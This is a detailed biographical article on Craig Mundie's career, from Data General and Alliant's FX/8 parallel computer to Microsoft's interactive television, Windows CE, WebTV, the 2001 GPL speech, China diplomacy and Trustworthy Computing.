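# The career of Craig Mundie, from Alliant Computer Systems to Microsoft and after

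## Early computing work and Alliant Computer Systems, 1970 to 1992

Craig Mundie (born 1949) is an American computer engineer and executive. He wrote system software in the 1970s, co-founded the parallel-computer maker Alliant Computer Systems in 1982, and joined Microsoft in 1992. He became Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer when Bill Gates gave up daily work there. He joined President Barack Obama's council of science advisers in 2009 and retired from Microsoft in 2014. He has since advised companies, including OpenAI.

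### Georgia Tech and Data General

In 1970, while still a student at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, Mundie took his first computing job at Systems Equipment Corporation, where he worked on an operating system for the Data General Nova. The Nova was a minicomputer, much smaller and cheaper than a mainframe, which a laboratory or a single department could buy. Data General, a Massachusetts company, later bought Systems Equipment, and Mundie went on to develop Data General's INFOS data-management system, software for storing and retrieving records. In 1977 he moved to the company's advanced development facility in North Carolina and eventually became its director.

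That outline comes from *Craig Mundie*, an official biography of his Microsoft years on the website of ITIF, a Washington think tank. It lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and a master's in information theory and computer science. *Captain Gadget*, a 1999 Seattle Times profile based on interviews with him, lists the same bachelor's degree but only "almost enough" computer courses for a master's. He may have finished the master's later, but this isn't clear from either account.

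The North Carolina facility housed the Fountainhead project, one side of a well-known contest inside Data General. By 1976 the company needed a new design that could handle larger memories, because its main rival, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), was well along with such a minicomputer, the VAX. Fountainhead was an ambitious attempt to design an entirely new architecture around high-level programming languages. A second team under Tom West started well after it and took the cautious route of extending Data General's existing Eclipse computer. West's machine, code-named Eagle, reached the market first as the Eclipse MV/8000. Tracy Kidder told the story from the Eagle team's side in *The Soul of a New Machine*, which won a Pulitzer Prize.

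Accounts differ on who led the losing team. The Seattle Times names Mundie. Ron Gruner, the engineer who later founded Alliant with him, writes on his personal website that he headed Fountainhead and is the "North Carolina Leader" of Kidder's book. The stronger evidence supports Gruner. *Breaking A Computer Barrier*, a newspaper article from September 1985, also names him as the leader of the North Carolina team, and it appeared only a few years after the events. The Seattle Times also describes the race as one against DEC, although the team that beat Fountainhead worked for the same employer. Mundie's directorship of the facility may explain the confusion, since he could have run the site at the end without having led the project from the start.

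Fountainhead produced a working computer. By Gruner's account it ran test programs faster than any commercial minicomputer and faster than IBM's 370/158, a mainframe that cost millions of dollars. It came too late, and Data General dropped it. In Redgate's interview *Ron Gruner*, Gruner called the company's division of its engineers into "warring camps" destructive. He left in May 1982 to start a company, and Mundie went with him.

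### The founding of Alliant

The two men aimed to fill a gap in the market between supercomputers and minicomputers. Supercomputers were the fastest machines of their time, and Cray Research sold them for millions of dollars each. Many engineers and scientists did their work on minicomputers such as the VAX, which were much slower and cheaper. Alliant meant to sell a machine that offered part of a supercomputer's speed at about a minicomputer's price, which the industry came to call a minisupercomputer.

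Mundie was vice-president of software. Rich McAndrew, who had worked with Gruner on the Eclipse, joined two months later as the third founder and took charge of hardware. The company was first called Dataflow Systems and became Alliant in 1985. Within six months the founders had a business plan, a basic design and $4.7 million from the investment firms Kleiner Perkins, Venrock and Hambrecht & Quist.

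Alliant's central idea came from David Kuck, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who had spent years studying how to break up a single program so that several processors could run parts of it at once. Alliant signed an agreement with him to commercialise the research. Splitting one program is harder than giving each processor a separate job, as many computers already did. Running separate jobs gets more work done in a day, but it doesn't shorten an engineer's wait for one long calculation. Alliant aimed to take an existing VAX program written in Fortran (the usual language of scientific computing), recompile it with no other change, and run it much faster on up to eight processors.

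Development took about two and a half years. Alliant told new employees that every other Saturday was a working day, and Gruner recalled that the building was empty on only three days in that time. The engineers tested the compiler, the operating system and the chip designs on emulators before the hardware existed, and Gruner credited this testing with making the system work when they first assembled it.

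### How eight processors shared one loop

Scientific programs spend much of their time in loops, which repeat the same few lines of code for each entry in a list of numbers. Alliant designed its main product, the FX/8, to run different repetitions of the same loop on different processors.

Alliant's computers relied partly on a parallelising compiler, FX/Fortran, which translated ordinary code so that several processors could share the work of one program. The company's 1986 brochure says the compiler searched a program for suitable loops and prepared them to run in parallel, with little or no rewriting by the programmer. The translated program could run on one to eight processors. A single instruction switched it from serial to parallel running in less than two microseconds. With a slower switch, dividing a short loop among several processors could have taken longer than running it on one.

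*Digital computer* (McAndrew, Mundie and colleagues, 1987) describes the hardware. It is a European patent application based on American filings of 22 July 1985, the day before Alliant announced the machine, and it lists eight inventors, including Gruner. Mundie also co-wrote a conference paper on the design, *The Architecture of the Alliant FX/8 Computer* (Perron and Mundie, 1986). His job title and these two documents make it safe to count him among the machine's principal designers, but they do not show which parts he designed.

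A program begins on one processor. When it reaches a parallel loop, that processor activates the idle ones and sends them the information they need to join in, including the number of the last iteration. Each processor then takes a new iteration as soon as it is free, so one that gets a short iteration starts another sooner. To request an iteration, a processor raises a "ready" line that runs to all the others. Every processor counts the raised lines and calculates its own next iteration from the total, so no central dispatcher is needed.

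When a loop iteration needed a result from an earlier one, the compiler inserted an "await" instruction before the step that needed the result and an "advance" instruction after the step that produced it. A small counter, the synchronisation register, held the number of the lowest iteration that had yet to produce its result. A processor that reached "await" paused until the counter showed that the earlier iteration had produced its result, and each "advance" added one to the counter. The machine had eight of these counters, so a loop with several dependencies could use a separate one for each.

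For example, a loop might compute A(I) = A(I-1) + B(I)*C(I) for I = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each new entry in the list A is the previous entry plus a product. The eight processors take iterations 1 to 8 and can do all eight multiplications at the same time, because no product depends on another. The additions must be done in order, because each one needs the previous entry. The processor running iteration 5 has its product ready but not A(4), so it waits at "await" until the counter reads 5, which means that iterations 1 to 4 have stored their results. It then adds, stores A(5) and executes "advance", which moves the counter to 6 and releases the processor running iteration 6.

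The time this saves depends on how much of each iteration can run independently. Suppose that a multiplication and an addition each take one unit of time. One processor takes 16 units to run eight iterations. Eight processors take nine units, one for all the multiplications and eight for the additions, which must run in turn, so they are less than twice as fast. A longer loop would not help much, because the additions alone take half of the single processor's time. If the independent part of each iteration instead takes seven units, eight processors finish the eight iterations in 15 units rather than 64, and the speedup approaches eightfold as the loop gets longer.

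When the loop ends, the processor that ran the last iteration continues with the serial code after it. McAndrew and colleagues chose this rule because that processor already has the correct program state and doesn't have to send anything back to the processor that started the loop.

This handling of dependent steps was a selling point against the established supercomputers. Their speed came from vector processing, in which one instruction operates on a whole row of numbers, and that works badly when each number depends on the one before. The FX/8's processors also had vector units, but Alliant's brochure emphasized the loops that a vector-only machine would have to run one step at a time.

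A rule named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl sets the limit for any such machine. If a fraction *f* of a program's work can run in parallel on *n* processors, and the rest must run on one, then the gain in speed is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

A fivefold gain on eight processors therefore requires (1 − *f*) + *f*/8 = 0.2, which gives *f* ≈ 0.914, so about 91% of the work must have run in parallel. Because the remaining 9% ran serially, the same program would run less than twelve times as fast as on one processor, even with an unlimited number of processors.

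The FX/8's measured speeds fell well short of its advertised peak. The brochure rates the machine at a peak of 94 megaflops (million arithmetic operations per second on numbers with fractional parts) but lists 9.8 on Linpack, a standard test that solves systems of equations, compared with 23 for the Cray-1S and 1.13 for DEC's VAX 8800. These figures come from the vendor but are not implausible, since Perron (1988), in *Concurrent Application of Multiple Processors to Individual Programs on the Alliant FX/8*, gives 0.5 to 23 megaflops on standard tests for the FX/8 and its one-processor sibling, the FX/1. On Linpack, the FX/8 was a bit over two-fifths as fast as an older Cray and nearly nine times as fast as a leading minicomputer, which roughly matches what the term "minisupercomputer" implied.

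### Growth and decline, 1985 to 1990

Alliant announced the FX/8 and FX/1 on 23 July 1985. The company claimed that a $450,000 version would run more than four times faster than a comparably priced VAX, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gruner quotes. Bell Labs used the machines for speech recognition and Boeing for flight simulators, and some government agencies bought them for cryptography. Revenue passed $30 million in 1986, the first full year of production. Alliant went public that December, and within a year investors valued it at nearly $500 million.

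Gruner's figures are consistent with the trade press of the time. Early in 1988 the news service Tech Monitor reported that Alliant had made a profit of $6.4 million in 1987. Turnover had risen 75% to $54 million, which implies turnover of about $31 million in 1986. Alliant had installed about 200 systems. It was about to buy Raster Technologies, a graphics company, for new shares worth $15.4 million, so that customers could see their results in three dimensions as the machine computed them.

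In September, Computerworld's *Too many minisupers and not enough buyers* (1988) reported that over the summer Celerity Computing had sold its assets, Saxpy faced bankruptcy, Multiflow was laying off staff, and Alliant had reported its first quarterly loss. Richard Shaffer, who published an industry newsletter, told the magazine that the market could support only one or two companies and that Convex, Alliant's chief rival, had the best chance. Alliant had introduced a model for under $100,000 in October 1987 and a second generation of machines in February 1988, but the price war attracted too few new customers to support so many manufacturers.

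Alliant lost $8.7 million on sales of $49.1 million in the first nine months of the year, and in the fourth quarter it cut about 75 jobs, or 17% of its workforce, Tech Monitor reported. The number of installed systems had meanwhile grown from 200 to more than 330. That December Alliant appointed Thomas Perkins, whose firm had invested at the start, as chairman, which the Los Angeles Times reported was a new position.

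Workstations, powerful desktop machines for a single engineer, undercut Alliant on price, as Alliant had meant to undercut Cray. Gordon Bell, then chief scientist of Stardent, another struggling hardware maker, wrote in *Technical Computing Alternatives* that a user could often do the same computation on a good PC, a workstation, a minicomputer or a minisupercomputer. Gruner names Sun and Apollo among the workstation makers that undercut Alliant. Apollo also had an agreement to resell Alliant's machines. When Alliant cut 40 jobs at headquarters and hired 50 people to sell abroad, Tech Monitor noted that this agreement had accounted for most of the company's overseas sales.

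In 1990 Alliant stopped designing its own processors and built its new FX/2800 around a standard Intel chip, the i860. This saved the company the cost of custom hardware, but competitors could buy the same chip. The changeover went badly at first. Tech Monitor reported that Alliant expected a loss in the first quarter of volume shipments, compared with a profit a year earlier, and sales of $20 million, below forecasts of $23 million to $24 million.

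### Mundie as chief executive, 1991 to 1992

Early in 1991 Alliant's directors deadlocked over strategy and asked Gruner to leave. Mundie took over as chief executive. The date and manner of the change come from Gruner's account. Founders at Work's *Ron Gruner*, a summary of a chapter in a book of interviews with company founders, also gives 1991 as the year he left and the company's direction as the reason.

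Mundie inherited a string of quarterly losses and responded by cutting back the company's operations abroad. Alliant sold its Swiss subsidiary in July 1991, then stopped selling directly in Europe and Japan, leaving European customers to local distributors. Mundie also moved the company upmarket with the Campus/800, launched in November, which joined clusters of FX/2800s into a system of up to 800 Intel processors. The smallest configuration that Tech Monitor (1991) priced, with 50 processors, cost $1.5 million. Alliant expected sales of $45 million for the year, less than in 1987.

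With 192 processors, the new machine reached 4.78 gigaflops (thousand megaflops) on a version of Linpack for massively parallel computers. At $5.21 million, it cost $1.1 million per gigaflop, half the figure for Cray's newest model, Tech Monitor reported. Alliant said the result meant 32 gigaflops for the full 800 processors, but even if every added processor contributed as much as the first 192, the total would be about 20. Thirty-two gigaflops was the machine's rated maximum, and the test had shown that real programs did not reach it.

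The plan seemed to work for one quarter. Alliant made a profit of $2 million in the last three months of 1991, compared with a loss of $3 million a year earlier, and 30% of its sales came from the Campus/800. But revenue had fallen 36%, to $11 million, and the company predicted a loss for the next quarter because the timing of such expensive orders was unpredictable, according to Tech Monitor. The first announced buyer was the University of Illinois, where Kuck had done the research that Alliant was first based on.

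Alliant ran out of money in the spring of 1992. After a late attempt to raise new capital, it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection and dismissed all but 60 of its 225 employees on a Friday in May, Tech Monitor reported. It announced this on Tuesday 26 May, according to USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992). The company stopped developing computers and kept a small staff to serve its existing customers. More than 650 of its systems were then in use at over 400 sites, according to a company profile, *Alliant Computer Systems Corporation*.

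In the Redgate interview, Gruner admitted three errors as chief executive: a "disastrous relationship" with the Japanese distributor, a missed product cycle, and spending cuts that were too late and too small. On his website he adds that the growing complexity of the systems delayed new products, a serious problem for a company that sold speed. All of this happened before Mundie took charge, and Gruner does not blame him. But Mundie was a founder and a senior manager throughout those years, so it is hard to separate him from the decisions. His own fifteen months or so in charge are harder to judge. He pulled out of the costly overseas operations, which addressed two of the errors on Gruner's list, and then staked the company on a few large sales when it did not have the cash to wait for them. Few of Alliant's competitors survived, so it is doubtful that any strategy open to him in 1991 would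 have saved the company.

Mundie's published comment on Alliant's failure is indirect. He told The Seattle Times that Bill Gates, when hiring him, said he liked "people who have been through experiences" and asked only that they learn from their mistakes. Mundie resigned as Alliant's president and chief executive to become general manager of Advanced Consumer Technologies at Microsoft. Tech Monitor reported that he stayed on Alliant's board to advise on selling the service business and liquidating the rest.

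## Microsoft products beyond the personal computer, 1992 to 2000

### Why Microsoft hired Mundie

Nathan Myhrvold, one of Gates's senior technologists, had written long memos about an operating system much smaller than the ones Microsoft made for PCs. He expected computers to end up inside televisions and other devices, and he persuaded Gates to create a post to build that business. A friend told him about Mundie, and the two met over dinner in Boston, The Seattle Times reported.

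Steven Sinofsky, then Gates's technical assistant, recalls in Hardcore Software's *022. Injecting New Ideas and IQ* that Gates used to describe Mundie, the former head of Alliant, as "having seen failure", apparently as a recommendation. Mundie also brought experience of running a larger company than the small software firm that Myhrvold, a physicist, had founded.

At Microsoft, Mundie first managed the Advanced Consumer Technologies group under Myhrvold. It grew into the Consumer Platforms Division, which he headed as a senior vice-president by 1997. A biography of him on Edge, a website of science essays, simplifies this slightly by saying that he joined in 1992 to create and run the division.

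### How Tiger worked

Mundie's first task was interactive television, the plan to send video and services on demand to a computer attached to the television. Cable and telephone companies were then announcing many trials. By January 1995 Microsoft had more than a dozen alliances in the field and was spending $150 million a year on interactive television and other advanced technologies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft, Sony to Develop Interactive TV Products*.

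The core of Microsoft's system was Tiger, a video server from Microsoft Research, the company's laboratories. *The Tiger Video Fileserver* (Barrera, Bolosky and colleagues, 1996) describes the design. Its nine authors include Myhrvold and Richard Rashid, the head of the laboratories, but not Mundie, whose job was to turn Tiger into a business.

Rival servers from Oracle and Silicon Graphics tended to use supercomputer-type hardware and to keep each film whole on a single server, so a popular film needed several copies. Tiger used ordinary PCs joined by a fast network switch and spread every film over all of them. *Distributed Schedule Management in the Tiger Video Fileserver* (Bolosky, Fitzgerald and Douceur, 1997) explains the method.

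Tiger cuts a film into blocks that each play for about one second. It stores each block on the next disk in sequence, which belongs to a different PC, and returns to the first disk after using them all. Each viewer's stream therefore moves to a new disk every second. Even if all the viewers choose the same film, the load spreads over all the disks, provided that they do not all start at the same moment.

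Tiger uses a schedule to prevent two viewers from needing the same disk at the same time. All streams move from disk to disk at the same pace, so streams that start without a conflict never develop one. Tiger therefore has to check for conflicts only when somebody starts a film.

The system that Bolosky and colleagues tested had 14 PCs with four disks each. Each disk could supply 10.75 streams at 2 megabits per second and still help to cover for a failed neighbour, which gives

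56 disks × 10.75 streams = 602 streams.

The schedule for this system is a loop of 56 seconds, one second per disk, divided into 602 slots of about 0.093 seconds each. Every disk works through the same loop, one second behind the disk before it. When a disk reaches a slot occupied by a viewer, its PC sends that viewer the next block. A new viewer waits until an empty slot reaches the disk that holds the start of the film, then keeps that slot until the film ends.

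Viewers waited about 1.8 seconds when the system was less than half full. At 95% of capacity the average wait was still under five seconds, but some viewers waited more than 20 seconds, and close to full capacity a few waited for almost the whole 56-second loop. Bolosky and colleagues advised against running it above 90% of capacity.

Disk failures were the other worry. At a demonstration for Gates, Myhrvold worked out how often the drives would break and joked that Microsoft would need people on roller skates to replace them. Tiger kept a second copy of every block, cut into four pieces and stored on the next four disks. When a PC failed, several others shared its work, so the system had to reserve only a fifth of its capacity for failures. When the researchers cut the power to one PC with the system at half load, all the missing blocks were lost within a span of about eight seconds.

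Each PC stored only the few seconds of the schedule that concerned its own disks, and passed the entries on to the next two PCs so that one failure could not erase them. The researchers called this a "coherent hallucination" because every machine acted on a master schedule that did not exist anywhere.

With all 14 PCs running, 23 blocks out of 4.1 million failed to arrive on time. About one block in 40,000 was missing when one PC was switched off and the rest ran at full load for an hour. These are good results for a server, but the streams contained a test pattern, and the receiving computers only checked that it arrived. An earlier version with 15 disks was rated for 68 streams at a higher quality, 6 megabits per second, according to Streaming Media Blog's *Some History of Microsoft’s NetShow Theater Server, from 1994, Originally Code-Named Tiger* (2023). Bolosky and colleagues thought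 about 1,000 PCs could deliver 30,000 to 40,000 streams, extrapolating from a system about one-seventieth of that size.

### The trials and the decision to shelve Tiger

Microsoft tested the full television system in households twice. *The Microsoft Interactive TV System* (Jones, 1997) reports a trial with 100 subscribers around Redmond, Microsoft's home town, from April 1995 to early 1997. The cable companies TCI and Viacom took part, and the trial used PCs in place of set-top boxes. In Japan, the telephone company NTT and the electronics maker NEC ran a larger trial, with 298 subscribers and set-top boxes, from March 1996 to April 1997.

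The Seattle Times places the Japanese trial in Tokyo, but Jones and Tech Monitor's report on the launch both place it in Yokosuka, a separate city to the south. The households had fibre-optic lines, over which they could order films, shop, play games and make telephone calls.

Jones was proud that the team delivered a working system on time. The team had also grown to more than 200 people, or about one for every two subscribers in the trials. Most of their effort went into designing a system for whole cities, so the ratio would have improved with wider deployment, but that never happened. In January 1995 an executive in Mundie's group had told the Los Angeles Times that set-top boxes from Sony and other makers would reach consumers in 1996, but Mundie shelved the project. The Seattle Times attributes this to television's slow move from analogue to digital and to costs that remained prohibitively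 high.

In Hardcore Software, Sinofsky writes that homes had no fast connections, cable companies were not prepared to run thousands of Windows servers, and Hollywood was not ready to distribute films this way. He argues that it is nearly always wrong to blame a company for failing to sell an idea before its time. He was a Microsoft insider, but the trials support him on the technology. Tiger could feed more streams from 14 PCs than the two trials had subscribers, so a faster server would not have saved the plan. Mundie's group did, however, misjudge the timing by many years.

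The Seattle Times's statement that Tiger never got past the pilot stage is true only of the television service. Microsoft went on to sell the server software as NetShow Theater Server.

### Windows CE

When Mundie shelved Tiger, he kept a small group working on interactive television and moved some of the development into operating systems for small devices. This work helped lead to Windows CE, Microsoft's small operating system for handhelds, set-top boxes, cars and other non-PC devices. Sinofsky remembers Windows CE as Mundie's official job in those years, although Mundie often managed other advanced projects.

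Microsoft created the first version of Windows CE for the Handheld PC, which shipped in 1996, according to *Information Appliances and Beyond*. Its designers wanted each product to be a companion to a desktop computer, so they kept much of the look and behaviour of desktop Windows. This helped people who already used Windows but suited a small screen less well. Mundie later argued against this approach, writing in an essay for Microsoft's 25th anniversary that the Windows desktop could not simply be moved to a television, a car or a mobile phone (Mundie, 2000).

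Mundie's division quickly expanded to more devices, producing software for palm-sized computers and for the Auto PC, a computer for cars, and working on early console games. In January 2000, Microsoft renamed the palm-sized machines Pocket PCs and released version 2.0 of Windows CE for cars (Microsoft, 2000). The company also returned to television with Microsoft TV, software it offered to cable operators and manufacturers, which ran on an adaptation of Windows CE (Microsoft, 1999).

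Windows CE outlasted Mundie's time in charge of it. Boulton (2003), in *Microsoft Touts its Embedded OS for Set-Top Boxes*, reported that Microsoft, still hoping for a lucrative television market, was preparing a new version with its latest video software and web browser. Microsoft also based its phone software on Windows CE until 2012, when it switched to the core of desktop Windows. Windows CE was the most durable product of Mundie's division, but it never gave Microsoft the hold on small devices that Windows gave it on PCs.

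### WebTV, Comcast and Thomson

By 1997 the internet had changed Microsoft's plans for television. Tiger's designers had assumed it would run on private cable and telephone networks, but WebTV Networks, a two-year-old company in Palo Alto, already sold internet access through a box attached to an ordinary television. On 6 April 1997, Mundie announced at a broadcasters' convention in Las Vegas that Microsoft would buy WebTV for about $425 million. The Seattle Times reported gasps, since the television industry knew that Microsoft was developing its own system.

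In the same speech, Mundie explained the strategy by noting that more than 98% of American households had a television but only about 40% had a PC (Mundie, 1997, *Speech Transcript*). He did not want to choose between the two machines, and told the broadcasters that Microsoft wanted "better PCs and better TVs". He announced that the next version of Windows would include software for receiving television broadcasts.

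Microsoft paid a high price for what WebTV had achieved. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 16th* puts it at $8,500 per existing customer, which implies only about 50,000 customers. Microsoft was paying for the technology, the staff and an early position in the market. Microsoft's *Form S-4 Registration Statement* shows that it also agreed to lend WebTV up to $30 million, and that $50 million of the price would stay in escrow for 18 months in case WebTV had misstated its affairs. The filing also discloses a conflict of interest. An investment firm owned by Paul Allen, Microsoft's co-founder and still a director, stood to receive about $44 million from the sale, roughly a tenth of the price.

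Microsoft (1997) announced on 1 August that the purchase was complete, after a government review. Steve Perlman, WebTV's co-founder, stayed as its chief executive and reported to Mundie. He later told The Seattle Times that Mundie had to defend the business to Gates and to Paul Maritz, the executive then in charge of it, who did not know how consumer electronics companies worked. In Perlman's retelling, Mundie told them, "Hey dude, we're not losing money, we're running a new business." Perlman was well disposed toward Mundie, who had helped him sell his company to Microsoft, but the story is believable. It also suggests that WebTV was losing money and that Microsoft's leaders had noticed.

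Perlman left in the spring of 1999. Microsoft used WebTV's technology in the Microsoft TV software for cable operators and in UltimateTV, a new service planned for Christmas 2000, according to W3C's *Developing TV Applications using Internet Technology* (2000). In February 2002, about five years after buying WebTV, Microsoft closed the UltimateTV business unit but kept the service, and raised the price of its programme for television developers. Directions on Microsoft's *TV Division Changes Signal New Realism About Market* (2002) attributes the changes to low demand and to Microsoft's growing reluctance to subsidise the market.

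The Seattle Times credits Mundie with Microsoft's investments of $1 billion in the cable operator Comcast in 1997 and $80 million in Thomson Multimedia, a French maker of television sets, in 1998. Microsoft probably chose Comcast for its lines and Thomson for its equipment, because Tiger's failure had shown that it could not reach the living room without fast lines and affordable digital equipment. The Thomson investment led to at least some joint work, since Thomson and Philips announced plans for new WebTV products in January 2000. The Comcast investment is harder to link to a product, and neither investment created the demand that was missing in 2002.

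### The 1998 promotion and the connected home

In December 1998 Mundie became senior vice-president for consumer strategy, reporting to Gates. The only others who reported to Gates were Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's president, and Rashid. Mundie told The Seattle Times that he had about two hours alone with Gates every two or three weeks, which he called "a very big dose" by Gates's standards. The new job gave him more influence, but he gave up responsibility for products. By January 2000 Jim Allchin was responsible for Windows CE and Rick Belluzzo ran the group that made consumer devices, Mundie explained in an interview (Microsoft, 2000).

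His main cause in the new post was Universal Plug and Play, a set of rules that lets devices on a home network find one another and exchange commands without manual setup. Mundie called himself the "godfather" of the initiative. He pictured lights, refrigerators and televisions all connected to a server in the home. In his anniversary essay, sensors in the pantry and the recycling bin keep track of the groceries, and a computer orders more, checks the family calendar for a delivery time and sends a reminder to the television or phone. He admitted that such a system would have to install and repair itself, because a household has no computer department, and identify people reliably.

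Others in the industry expected devices to connect straight to the internet, with no server in the home. This threatened Microsoft commercially, since it hoped to sell the operating system for those servers. Mundie did not rely entirely on the home server. In the January 2000 interview he said that PCs could control other appliances "when PCs are present", and he expected people to use Microsoft's online services from any device. But Microsoft was still promoting the PC as the centre of home entertainment that autumn. TV Technology's *The (Re)Selling of Interactive TV* reported reviewers' complaints that the multimedia features of the new Windows ME made the system unstable.

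The rival view was closer to what happened. Most connected televisions, speakers, cameras and thermostats now reach their makers' servers through a simple router, and people control them from a phone. Mundie was right that ordinary appliances would contain computers and go online, but the server that coordinates them is usually in a data centre, where Microsoft's dominance of home PCs gave it no special advantage. Some lighting and security systems use a small hub in the house, and Universal Plug and Play survives in a smaller role, helping televisions and media players find each other on a home network.

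## Research, strategy and technology policy at Microsoft, 1998 to 2014

### The 1999 mission to China

After his 1998 promotion, Mundie worked on problems that crossed Microsoft's divisions, and many of them involved governments. By early 2002 he was chief technical officer for advanced strategies and policy, still reporting to Gates. According to the introduction to *RSA 2002 Conference* (Mundie, 2002), a speech to security specialists, he coordinated plans that several product groups had to carry out together and dealt with intellectual property and the protection of critical infrastructure.

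Mundie's work in China began in 1999, when Gates sent him to find out why people there disliked Microsoft so much, as Kirkpatrick reported in *How Microsoft conquered China* (2007). The company had arrived in 1992 and charged the same prices as elsewhere. Nearly everyone used Windows, but hardly anyone paid for it, because counterfeit copies cost a few dollars on the street. Microsoft sued companies for copying its software and regularly lost. It went through five country managers in five years. Beijing's city government began installing Linux, a free operating system, on its workers' PCs, and Chinese security officials worried that American software might be used to spy on them.

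Mundie concluded that Microsoft was sending executives to China who were too junior, focusing too much on sales and failing to cooperate with the government. He began visiting China four or five times a year and took 25 of the company's 100 vice-presidents on a week-long tour. He hired Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, to advise him and make introductions. He told Chinese leaders that Microsoft wanted to help them build a software industry, which would give China its own reasons to enforce copyright.

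In June 2002 Microsoft agreed with China's planning commission to invest $750 million over three years in areas such as training and research (Microsoft, 2002). Directions on Microsoft (2002) noted that the Chinese government had made no public commitments in return.

Wang (2010), in the state-run China Daily article *The man behind Microsoft*, writes that Mundie directed the company's China strategy for 13 years, which would put his start in about 1997. The 1999 date is more reliable. A later Institute for Systems Biology biography of Mundie also gives 1999, and Wang places President Hu Jintao's visit to Microsoft in 2008, although Kirkpatrick had already described the visit in 2007.

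### The speech against the GPL

Linux was also becoming a competitor in the United States. On 3 May 2001 Mundie attacked its licence in *The Commercial Software Model* (2001), a speech at New York University's business school. Directions on Microsoft (2001) interpreted the speech as an attempt to win public and political support for proprietary software and raise doubts about Linux.

Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write, and anyone may change the code and pass it on. The GNU General Public License (GPL), written by the programmer Richard Stallman, requires anyone who distributes a program that includes GPL code to put the whole program under the GPL and make all its source code available.

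Mundie argued that many internet companies had collapsed because they gave away their most valuable product and hoped to earn money from something else. Successful software companies, he said, charged enough to cover their research and spent the profits on more research, which they could do only because the law protected their intellectual property. He thought the GPL would push software companies into the failed model. Once buyers could copy a program freely, nobody could charge more than the cost of distribution, and the money for research would disappear.

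He also argued that the GPL cut companies off from public knowledge. Businesses had long turned publicly funded research into products, as they had with speech recognition, but they could not build on GPL code without giving away their own. He called this effect "viral". He thought open source in general carried security risks and tended to split programs into incompatible versions.

His alternative was "shared source", under which customers and partners could read Microsoft's code while the company kept its rights. Microsoft had already licensed Windows code to more than 100 academic institutions and offered it free to over 1,000 large American customers, and Mundie announced a trial in 12 more countries. Microsoft's online copy of the speech now contains the sentence "Shared Source is Open Source", which reverses his meaning by omitting the "not" that appears in Linux Today's *Prepared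 Text of Remarks by Craig Mundie, MS Sr. VP*.

The Free Software Foundation, Stallman's organisation, replied the next day in *The GNU General Public License Protects Software Freedoms* (2001). On 15 May, Perens (2001) published a joint answer, *Free Software Leaders Stand Together*, with nine co-signers, including Stallman and Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. They summed up shared source as "Look but don't touch". They argued that open source was unlike the failed internet companies because its developers shared the cost of software they all needed. A group of users had built Apache, the leading web server, this way. They also accused Microsoft of adding incompatible features to open standards to trap customers, and said the company feared the GPL because the licence would force it to publish such changes.

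The two sides disagreed partly about what the GPL required. A company that adds 500 lines of GPL code to its own 100,000-line program and sells the result must offer its buyers the source code for all 100,500 lines and let them pass on copies. A company that only runs Linux on its servers has no such duty. Mundie described the first case correctly, but he also warned of a threat to "any organization making use of" GPL software, which would include the second. Perens and the co-signers were right to object that the requirement does not apply to other programs on the same computer or to a company's data.

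In a response that Webster (2001) excerpted in *Microsoft's Craig Mundie responds to his critics*, Mundie still maintained that only the commercial model could sustain real economic growth. But Red Hat, which sold support for Linux, passed $1 billion in annual revenue in 2012, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. Mundie was right that such companies would have to earn their money from something other than the code, but wrong to expect that they could not pay for serious development.

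Microsoft changed its position gradually. In 2009 it released drivers for Linux under the GPL, the licence Mundie had attacked. In November 2014, shortly before he retired, it announced that it would release the core of .NET, the software platform he had promoted in the same speech, as open source under a less demanding licence than the GPL. It bought GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source code, in 2018. Two years later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and formerly its chief lawyer, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

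### Windows source code for governments

Shared source was most useful to Mundie in diplomacy. In January 2003 Microsoft announced the Government Security Program, which gave national governments controlled access to Windows source code so they could check its security (Microsoft, 2003). Mundie led the programme, which was partly a response to foreign governments' interest in Linux, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft to Open Windows Code to Foreign Governments*.

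Microsoft (2003) reported that China signed the agreement on 28 February and that Gates briefed President Jiang Zemin on it the same day. Kirkpatrick traces the offer to Mundie's talks with Chinese security officials and adds that it let China install its own cryptography in its government's copies of Windows.

Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003) called the source code programme a "modest extension" of an earlier one, so Kirkpatrick is only partly right that Microsoft had never allowed such access before. Governments could already read Windows code, but now they could also modify its security features. They had to visit Microsoft's campus to see the most sensitive parts. Inspection could not prove that tens of millions of lines of code were harmless, but it gave officials a reason to keep using Windows. By September 2004 the programme had grown from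 two signatories to about 30, and Microsoft had added the code for Office, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004).

Microsoft's position in China improved. Kirkpatrick estimated its 2007 revenue there at more than $700 million, triple its 2004 sales but only about 1.5% of its worldwide total. Mundie's diplomacy was one of several causes. Microsoft had opened its admired Beijing research laboratory in 1998, before his first mission, and it later cut prices, selling Windows and Office together to students for $3. Gates conceded that tolerating piracy had helped Windows compete with Linux. Human rights groups criticized Microsoft's close partnership with the government. In 2010 Mundie told Wang that piracy was still Microsoft's biggest economic problem in China.

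### Trustworthy Computing

People other than foreign officials also doubted the security of Windows. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's web server software. That November, at a company forum in California, Mundie presented a system for scoring Microsoft's progress on security and privacy (eWeek, *Microsoft Seeks to Build Trust in Software*, 2001). The system was the start of Trustworthy Computing, which Microsoft launched as a company-wide programme in 2002.

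Mundie and three colleagues, Pierre de Vries, Peter Haynes and Matt Corwine, developed the idea in a white paper, *Trustworthy Computing*, in 2002. They set four goals:

- Security: systems withstand attack and protect their data.
- Privacy: people control information about themselves.
- Reliability: a product works when its user needs it.
- Business integrity: the vendor deals with customers responsibly and responsively.

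For each goal, "Trustworthy Computing" asks a company to state its intentions, build them into its working practices and collect evidence that the practices work. A promise to protect customers' data, for example, would need rules for the engineers who handle the data and audits to check that they follow the rules.

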